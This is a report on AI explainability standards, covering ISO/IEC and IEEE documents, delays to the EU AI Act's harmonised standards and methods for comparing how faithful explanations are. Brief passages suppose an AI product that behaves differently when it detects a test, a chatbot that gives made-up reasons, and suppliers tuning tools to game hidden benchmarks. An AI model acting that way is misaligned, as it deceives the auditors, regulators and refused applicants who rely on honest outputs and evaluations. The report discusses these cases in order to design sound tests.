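Narrowing the subject should also help in principle. IEEE's *Standard for Explainability Capability Evaluation of Anti-Fraud Artificial intelligence (AI) Systems*, or P3820, covers a single use and would specify indicators and procedures for evaluating explanations. IEEE authorised the project in June 2023 and still lists it as active. It is within the usual four years, so it is not yet late, but it is too early to tell whether a narrow standard is quicker.

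Scheduled revision lets a committee publish something imperfect and correct it later. ISO normally reviews a technical specification after three years, which for TS 6254 means 2028. IEEE makes a standard inactive if it isn't revised within ten years, so IEEE 7001 could stay in force unchanged until 2031, nine years after the release of ChatGPT. Either body can act sooner if enough people volunteer.

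Even a small revision can be slow. The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, came out four months before ChatGPT. ISO/IEC registered an amendment on 27 October 2023, and the committee ballot on it opened almost exactly a year later. Other projects sometimes had to go ahead before the amendment was finished. A proposal for guidance on the risks of generative AI, on a Bureau of Indian Standards form, used the amendment's definition of generative AI while the amendment was still a working text. If that definition changed, the guidance would need to be checked again.

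ISO has a faster way of updating lists. A maintenance agency looks after the country codes in ISO 3166, and it issued a code for South Sudan in August 2011, a month after the country became independent, without anyone having to redraft the standard. SC 42 could similarly keep the duties in a standard fixed and let a small group of experts maintain the list of accepted tests, although agreeing on a test of explanations is far harder than agreeing on two letters.

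## What has the delay meant for European law?

Few people are legally required to follow ISO and IEEE standards, so a late one rarely changes the law. The EU's AI Act depends much more on standards, because it sets broad duties for high-risk systems and leaves the technical detail to European standards. These did not exist when the EU published the Act in July 2024. They ran late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties by a year or more.

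### What the Act leaves to standards

High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can deny people a loan. It also explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect.

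Article 13 requires suppliers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives anyone significantly harmed by a decision based on such a system the right to ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas such as lending, hiring and education.

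In the loan example, Article 13 would help the loan officer, and Article 86 would help the woman the bank refused. Neither article prescribes a method, so the bank could use Shapley scores, a counterfactual or a short list of rules. The Act also does not specify how to check whether the explanation is right. If the network used only her postcode, a letter that gave her debts as the reason would probably breach Article 86, because debts that made no difference could hardly be a main element of the decision. But she would have to suspect the letter was wrong before she could complain.

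With a harmonised standard, the supplier could know in advance what to build and test. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write these standards at the Commission's request. The Commission then assesses each one and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The EU has regulated many products in this way since 1985.

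Suppliers may show compliance without following a standard, but the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a 2025 letter from the official who investigates complaints about EU institutions, points out that a standard can be the only practical way. A large company can pay engineers and lawyers to work out what "sufficiently transparent" means for its model, which would be much harder for a supplier with ten employees.

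In February 2026, the European Commission gave the Ombudsman a list of the articles of the AI Act for which it had requested standards. The list includes Article 13, which covers the information suppliers must provide, but not Article 86, which covers the right to an explanation. Banks will therefore have to interpret that right without a harmonised standard, although they can use whatever information their suppliers provide under Article 13.

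### Missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that they set up in June 2021. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, records most of what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
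| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures |
| 27 July 2026 | The law postponing the high-risk duties takes effect |
| October 2026 | The first standard comes out, on quality management |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

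The first deadline was probably never realistic. It allowed 23 months, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, which covers a similar subject to the new quality management standard, took 40. For almost 14 of the 23 months, JTC 21 was drafting for a law whose final text the EU had not yet published. The quality management standard appeared about 41 months after the request.

Problems with explainability caused little of the delay. The standard on quality management was about 18 months late, even though writing it doesn't require an agreed test of explanations.

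In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission reported problems with the standards' structure and scope, how they related to one another, and how detailed their technical requirements were. The lack of a test for explanations could contribute to a lack of detail, but the other problems could arise in standards on almost any subject.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) responded to the delay by asking JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards could be available by the last quarter of 2026. As of October 2026, all the standards except the one on quality management were still in development.

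### The 2026 postponement

The second recital of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives late standards as one reason for the postponement. The national authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires were also late. According to the recital, these delays together had created "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

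The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the duties for Annex III uses would have begun. It delayed those duties by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as surgical robots, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

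A bank that refuses someone a loan in early 2027 can use a system whose supplier has not yet had to comply with Article 13. The effect may outlast the postponement, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start lets more systems qualify.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in a different chapter from the suppliers' duties, so a refused applicant could argue that it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The bank could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules on those systems do not apply until December 2027.

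A person refused a loan may already have a right to an explanation under EU data protection law. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It said the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the personal data. This comes close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful to how the system reached its decision. But the right applies to automated decisions, so a bank might dispute the claim if a loan officer had a real say in the refusal.

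*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU mostly gained time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The postponement did not settle what "sufficiently transparent" means, but it could still help suppliers a good deal if the standards arrive soon. If they came out in September 2027, suppliers would have about three months to redesign and test their systems, and the EU would face pressure to postpone the duties again.

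### The transparency draft and the ISO/IEC documents

The main European draft standard on transparency, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and human oversight. It would add detail to Articles 12 to 14 of the Act. As with IEEE 7001, the requirements on logs are probably easier to write than those on interpreting outputs.

The EU could have saved years if it had been able to rely on ISO/IEC documents. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management, and compared it with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the two management systems, and ruled the standard unsuitable.

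ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad and can concern the company's own goals. The EU AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a bank's model refuses 300 creditworthy applicants a year. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the bank could count the lost interest as a business risk. It would also have to consider the applicants, but it would decide how much risk was acceptable. Under the Act, quality management has to support legal requirements that protect the applicants, whatever the bank's commercial goals.

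In a 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted standards that addressed risks to individuals and set requirements for AI systems and products themselves. Much existing international work focused on risks to organisations. CEN and CENELEC have since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but a European standard becomes a harmonised one only if it is developed in response to a Commission request, and it gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission cites it.

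ISO/IEC TS 6254 would have been a poor fit for Article 13 of the EU AI Act. The Commission's checklist for assessing harmonised standards calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce, but TS 6254 describes many methods and requires none of them. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency that an assessor can check, but the draft that the Joint Research Centre reviewed scored poorly on information to users.

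The same checklist creates a problem for prEN 18229-1, because researchers have no agreed general test of faithfulness. The drafters could require suppliers to document their explanation method and its known limits, which an assessor can verify fairly easily. Alternatively, they could write narrow tests for particular uses, such as checking whether a lending model relies on postcodes. Requiring documentation would be quicker, but a supplier could comply and still provide false explanations.

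As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code gives no presumption of compliance.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

In 2016 and 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that large technology companies were using JTC 21 to create permissive standards that could seriously weaken the Act. It drew on social media, public documents and interviews with more than ten people involved in the standards work.

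According to the campaigners' figures, reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), 54 of the committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Almost a quarter of those 78 represented US companies.

The Commission has no official figures, but it cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. The Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

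These two majorities are hard to reconcile, though a self-employed consultant who advises a technology company could count as business in one and as independent in the other. The questionnaire also covered the working groups, but the public cannot check its results, which are on an internal platform. Neither figure shows who writes most of the text. An employee whose company pays for 20 hours a week on a draft can easily have more influence than three volunteers who join a monthly call.

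Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and release meeting minutes. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standard-setting and noted that the organisers remind participants of the code of conduct at the start of each meeting. Under that code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal who else took part without those people's consent.

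Seven Commission officials can observe JTC 21's work, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because they would exclude companies that supply AI systems. The committee needs those companies' technical knowledge, but publishing experts' affiliations would not exclude anyone. The Commission's main reservation about publishing them was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

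In 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. The Commission argues that this ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard. But in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman points out that the Court took no position on such documents.

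The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparent procedures, and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request on 27 November, though the Commission does not have to follow it.

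Openness can conflict with speed, because a small drafting group may finish sooner but has fewer seats for consumer groups and trade unions. These organisations take part in JTC 21, and the EU helps fund them, but the Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of participation make it hard for them to contribute. Publishing minutes and affiliations would slow the drafting much less than adding members would, so the Ombudsman's request is compatible with the emergency measures.

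### The October 2026 proposal

In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on standardisation with a new one. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the new regulation aims to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim results to support claims of compliance, and allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system. Other standards organisations could also contribute, which might give IEEE a larger role.

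The proposal also clarifies when the Commission can use "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself when no suitable standard is ready. The AI Act already allows these, but in February 2026 the Commission was not planning any for AI. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

Reactions to the proposal have been mixed. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the changes should give smaller companies more representation.

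SMEUnited, which represents small businesses, objects in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal risks reducing small firms' role in standard-setting to supporting EU legislation. Small firms also use standards to make compatible products and win customers. If the Commission's deadlines took up most of the available experts' time, work on those standards could suffer.

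A four-year schedule would also have been too slow for the AI Act's original timetable. It would have produced the standards in May 2027, four years after the request and nine months after the duties for lending and hiring systems were due to start. Common specifications could have arrived sooner, but officials writing one on explanations would have lacked an agreed test, just as JTC 21 did. Interim results might have helped more. For example, a supplier could have used an early draft to start keeping logs while the experts continued to argue about explanations.

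## How could standards let models be compared?

A harmonised standard would help a bank check whether a lending system meets the AI Act's requirements. If two systems both met them, the bank would still have to choose, and it might prefer the one that explained its decisions better. "Better" could mean three things, each of which needs a different measurement.

| What to compare | Question about a loan refusal | Closest tool so far |
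|---|---|---|
| What the developer discloses | Has the supplier said which past loans it used to train the model? | ISO/IEC 12792 and the Foundation Model Transparency Index |
| What explanation functions the system has | Can the refused applicant ask why? | The levels in IEEE 7001 |
| How faithful the explanations are | Is the reason she gets the true one? | Research tests, but no agreed standard |

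A supplier can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it could publish every detail of its training data but sell a system that gives no reasons for its outputs. A secretive rival could sell a system that answers every question, but falsely.

### Comparing what developers disclose

ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (November 2025), gives suppliers and buyers a common set of headings. SC 42 wrote it with JTC 21, the European committee. It defines the kinds of information that people may need about an AI system and explains why different stakeholders need them. The final draft arranges the headings in four levels.

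| Level | Some of the headings | What a lending supplier might write |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Societal context, environmental context | Refusals could cut people in poorer districts off from credit |
| System | Applicability, organisational processes, quality and performance | For personal loans, not mortgages |
| Model | Technical characteristics, data used, functional correctness | A neural network that predicts repayment correctly 85% of the time |
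| Dataset | Provenance, biases and limitations, maintenance | 200,000 loans from 2015 to 2022, few of them to self-employed people |

With these headings, the bank could compare two suppliers' documents and see whether one had left out the limitations of its data. The headings don't specify how much detail is enough. ISO/IEC offer the taxonomy as a basis for standards on particular technologies, industries or regions. A standard for lending could, for example, require suppliers to report the number of self-employed borrowers in the data.

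The Foundation Model Transparency Index does set criteria of this kind for companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies.

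The average score was just under 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle, and the researchers suspect these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

The average was 58 in 2024, but part of the fall may come from changes in the method. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators substantially for 2025. They also compiled six companies' reports themselves, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted its own. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing power it had used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. A standards committee that changed its criteria in this way could score one round under both versions to show how much of any difference came from the change.

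The index barely covers explanations. The closest indicator concerns whether users can see the model's intermediate tokens, which include its written reasoning. No indicator tests whether that reasoning is faithful, so a company could score 100 while its chatbot made up reasons.

The total also gives every indicator the same weight. Publishing the terms of use earns as much as disclosing the size of the training data, so two companies with 40 points each could have disclosed quite different things. Anthropic and OpenAI are easier to compare, because Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, and others besides. Those two were about rewards for people who report flaws and the policy on keeping and deleting data. A buyer who did not care about them could call Anthropic more transparent without deciding how much each indicator mattered.

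### Labels that software can read

Reading a hundred disclosures for every product takes a long time. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each AI system carry a machine-readable "risk manifest", which it compares to the nutrition label on food. The manifest would be a file with standard fields, including purpose, data, performance, bias, energy use and known limitations, that buyers' and regulators' software could read automatically. The schema that IEEE dropped from P2976 was based on the same idea.

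Their example is a system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. Its file gives scores of 0.92 and 0.87 on two measures of bias, classes the system as high-risk under the AI Act and records that nobody has validated it for children. A children's hospital could search 50 such files and discard the unsuitable systems in seconds. Countries would not have to agree on one definition of fairness, because each file would state the definition used and each regulator could apply its own threshold.

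The same approach could help with the disagreement between ISO and IEEE over explanations. Wasi and colleagues include a field for the interpretability tools a system offers. A standard could add a field for whether the reasons a system gives are rationales or justifications. A bank could then reject any product that offered only justifications.

A supplier could still enter something false. Wasi and colleagues distinguish a file's integrity (nobody has altered it since the supplier signed it) from its truthfulness. A digital signature protects integrity, but a supplier can sign a result from test data chosen because the system did well on it. Wasi and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to be able to rerun the evaluation on the same data.

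They expect manifests to spread through purchasing rules, without a treaty. One precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which became a common requirement after a US executive order and later purchasing rules. A large bank or health service could likewise start asking for manifests before ISO finished a standard on them, though suppliers might then face a different form from each customer.

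### Ranking systems by their explanation functions

An IEEE 7001 assessment gives a product a level from 0 to 5 for each of five groups. In the drafters' examples, the hospital vacuum cleaner has higher levels than the robot teddy bear. The third product in this table is an invented companion robot. It can tell its owner what it would do in a given situation, but its maker provides little else.

| Product | Users | Public | Certifiers | Investigators | Lawyers |
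|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Teddy bear | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Companion robot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The vacuum cleaner scores (2,2,3,3,4) and the teddy bear scores (2,1,2,2,2), so they tie for users and the vacuum cleaner scores higher for the other four groups. A buyer can therefore rank the vacuum cleaner higher without deciding which groups matter most.

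The rank of the companion robot, at (4,1,1,2,2), depends on how much weight each group gets. It scores higher than the teddy bear for users but lower for certifiers, and higher than the vacuum cleaner for users but lower for every other group. With equal weight for all five groups, the average levels are 2.8 for the vacuum cleaner, 2.0 for the companion robot and 1.8 for the teddy bear. If users count for 60% and the other groups for 10% each, the companion robot comes first with 3.0, followed by the vacuum cleaner with 2.4 and the teddy bear with 1.9.

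These averages are less precise than they look because they count every step as equally valuable. In the draft, moving up one level can mean building a difficult new function for users or just supplying another document for lawyers. The levels for users are also not cumulative, so the companion robot might lack the manual that comes with the teddy bear. A fair comparison would list every level a product meets for users, not only the highest.

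Many pairs of products will have no clear winner. If levels from 0 to 5 were assigned at random, one product would match or beat the other for all five groups in fewer than one in seven pairs. Real products should be easier to rank, since a careful maker will probably serve several groups well.

Setting minimum levels avoids the need for weights. A care home could require level 2 for users and level 3 for investigators, and only the vacuum cleaner would qualify. That may suffice, because the care home mainly needs to know whether a product is good enough.

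### The right kind of evidence

A system can have an explanation function that gives the wrong kind of answer. Priyadershi developed a rubric for explanations that carmakers use as safety evidence. Its 19 criteria come from three ISO publications and a University of York guide on the safety of machine learning. For each of six types of explanation method, the rubric records whether the output satisfies, partly satisfies or fails each criterion.

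One criterion requires a chain of causes from a condition on the road to dangerous behaviour. SHAP fails this criterion because it produces a ranked list of features, and even a perfect list contains no such chain. A structural causal model, a diagram of causes and effects with a way to calculate how strongly each affects the next, meets the criterion.

A method gets two points for each of the four criteria for identifying hazards that it satisfies, and one point for each that it partly satisfies. The causal model got 8 out of 8, while the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, got 3. Causal methods also had a clear lead in investigating incidents and managing data, but no lead at the other four stages of a system's life, which include verification and monitoring on the road.

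Evidence of the right kind could still be wrong. The researchers altered 1,996 clips of real driving in seven ways, such as by adding fog or changing the brightness. In their main analysis, the causal model found a path to the car's course from only three of the seven alterations, although a simple comparison of altered and unaltered clips showed effects from all seven. In one case, changing the brightness moved the predicted course by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness only eighth among the features.

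A lending standard could use a similar rubric as a first filter. For example, a ranked list of features can't show whether changing only the postcode would change a decision, so a bank that needs to know this can rule out that method without testing it. But the scoring involves judgement. The four researchers all work for NVIDIA, which sells driving technology, and they scored the methods themselves. They also gave "causal" a strict meaning that the writers of the safety standards may not have intended. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring.

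### What a test of faithfulness would have to fix

A standard for comparing how faithful two systems' explanations are would have to fix at least seven things.

| What to fix | In a lending test | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether the applicant's postcode led to her refusal | One laboratory examines single refusals and another examines the model in general |
| Data | 1,000 refused applications, chosen by the laboratory | The supplier picks easy cases |
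| Model access | The tool may submit altered applications but cannot see the weights | A tool with full access looks better than one without it |
| Method settings | The baseline, the software version and the number of samples | Two laboratories get different Shapley scores for the same refusal |
| Metric | How often the tool ranks the decisive feature first | Each supplier reports the measure that favours its tool |
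| Uncertainty | A set number of repeat runs and a margin of error | A lucky run looks like a better product |
| Audience | Applicants without technical training | An explanation that only engineers can follow passes for the public |

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark already fixes several of these for research methods, on much simpler tasks. SC 42 has also dealt with some of them for predictions. *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (ISO/IEC TS 4213, 2022) covers models that sort cases into classes, such as loans that borrowers will or will not repay. It requires testers to compare models on the same test data, none of which may overlap with the training data.

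TS 4213 also warns about less obvious mistakes. If a model is meant to tell native Spanish speakers from others, and recordings of the same person appear in both the training and the test data, the model may recognise the person instead of the accent. If all the pictures of cats are high-resolution and all those of dogs are low-resolution, a model may learn to tell the resolutions apart instead of the animals.

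Planted tests of explanations could go wrong in a similar way. If every invented application from the refused district also had a round income, the network might learn to rely on the round numbers instead of the district. A tool that correctly identified income as the cause would then lose points, unless the laboratory had first checked what the network had learned.

TS 4213 has a clause on whether a difference between models could be due to chance. Suppose two tools examine the same 1,000 planted refusals, and tool A finds the decisive postcode in 930 while tool B finds it in 910. If A succeeds on 25 cases where B fails, and B succeeds on 5 where A fails, A is almost certainly better, because luck would produce such a lopsided split less than one time in a thousand. If A alone succeeds on 90 cases and B alone on 70, luck would produce the split more than one time in ten. The totals are the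 same both times, so a standard should require laboratories to report the cases on which the tools differ. The McNemar test, one of those listed in TS 4213, calculates these probabilities.

Ground truth, the known right answer for each case, is harder to carry over because a laboratory would generally have to plant the answer or make a narrow change, such as swapping a postcode.

ISO/IEC 25059 could help with deciding what to report. It is a quality model, or structured list of the qualities a good AI system should have. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the draft of a second edition, lists nine main product qualities, such as reliability, security and safety. Transparency comes under "interaction capability", one of the nine. Explainability is not a listed product quality, and the definitions mention it only in a note on reducing societal and ethical risks.

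SC 42's planned new edition of the companion document ISO/IEC 25058, titled *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, will contain a set of measures for these qualities. A measure of faithfulness would fit well there, if the committee could agree on one.

SC 42 is revising all three measurement documents. ISO lists the 2023 edition of 25059 as due for revision, and ISO/IEC's draft *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* will replace TS 4213.

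| Document | Current edition | Revision, as of mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213, on classification performance | First, October 2022 | Draft International Standard, registered in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25059, on AI quality | First, June 2023 | Draft second edition, on which voting closed in March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058, on evaluating AI quality | First, January 2024 | New project registered |

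The new version of 4213 will cover more kinds of tasks, such as predicting amounts and making recommendations. Its published scope does not mention explanations.

### Developers who optimise for the score

Once a score affects sales, developers will work to raise it. This is mostly harmless when the score measures disclosure, because a company has to publish something to earn a point. In the 2024 transparency index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounted for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58.

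A supplier that knew the 1,000 planted cases could raise its faithfulness score by tuning its tool to cite postcodes more often, whether or not they mattered. The laboratory should therefore keep the cases secret. But ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, a technical report that reached its final draft in December 2025, warns that developers who compete on a leaderboard can end up fitting their systems even to hidden data.

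Suppose a supplier submits 50 versions of a tool, each with a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will probably score about 92% by luck alone. A laboratory can deal with this by limiting the number of entries and using new cases in each round. New cases are cheaper for planted tests than for medical scans, because a computer can generate loan applications but doctors have to label scans.

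Secret cases would not catch a product that behaved differently whenever it detected a test. Wasi and colleagues suggest spot-checking systems in use and withdrawing certificates when live results differ from the certified ones. They also want suppliers to explain why they chose a particular measure, so that auditors can question a convenient choice. They have not tested these safeguards. In lending, an inspector could run the postcode test on last month's refusals and compare the results with the bank's letters.

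### Separate scores for each use and audience

A single score can hide the result that matters most. The ISO/IEC report on benchmarking gives the example of driverless cars, for which failing to recognise a pedestrian is much worse than failing to recognise a street sign. If a system scored 95% on nine kinds of object and 45% on pedestrians, its average would still be 90%.

An average across audiences has the same weakness, so a standard could instead require separate scores for each use and each audience. But this would mean a lot of testing, which small suppliers could struggle to afford.

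The ISO/IEC report considers limiting the work by matching the amount of testing to the possible harm. It contrasts a simple model that estimates disposable income to choose adverts with a large neural network that does so to decide on housing loans. The supplier of the advertising model might only have to disclose some basic facts, while the supplier of the lending model would also have to pass tests of faithfulness and tests with applicants.

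Given several scores, a supplier will advertise its best one. A standard could require it to publish all of them together, as the drafters of IEEE 7001 wanted for their five groups. Regulators or buyers could then set a minimum for each score. The results for two invented lending products might look like this:

| Result | Product A | Product B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required facts that the supplier disclosed | 90% | 60% | 50% |
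| Letters that gave the true reason for a refusal | 71% | 96% | 95% |
| Applicants who understood the letter | 90% | 70% | 65% |

Product A has the higher average, 84% against 75%, so the bank would choose it if it looked only at that score. But product A would give the wrong reason in 29 of every 100 letters, so only product B meets all three minimums.
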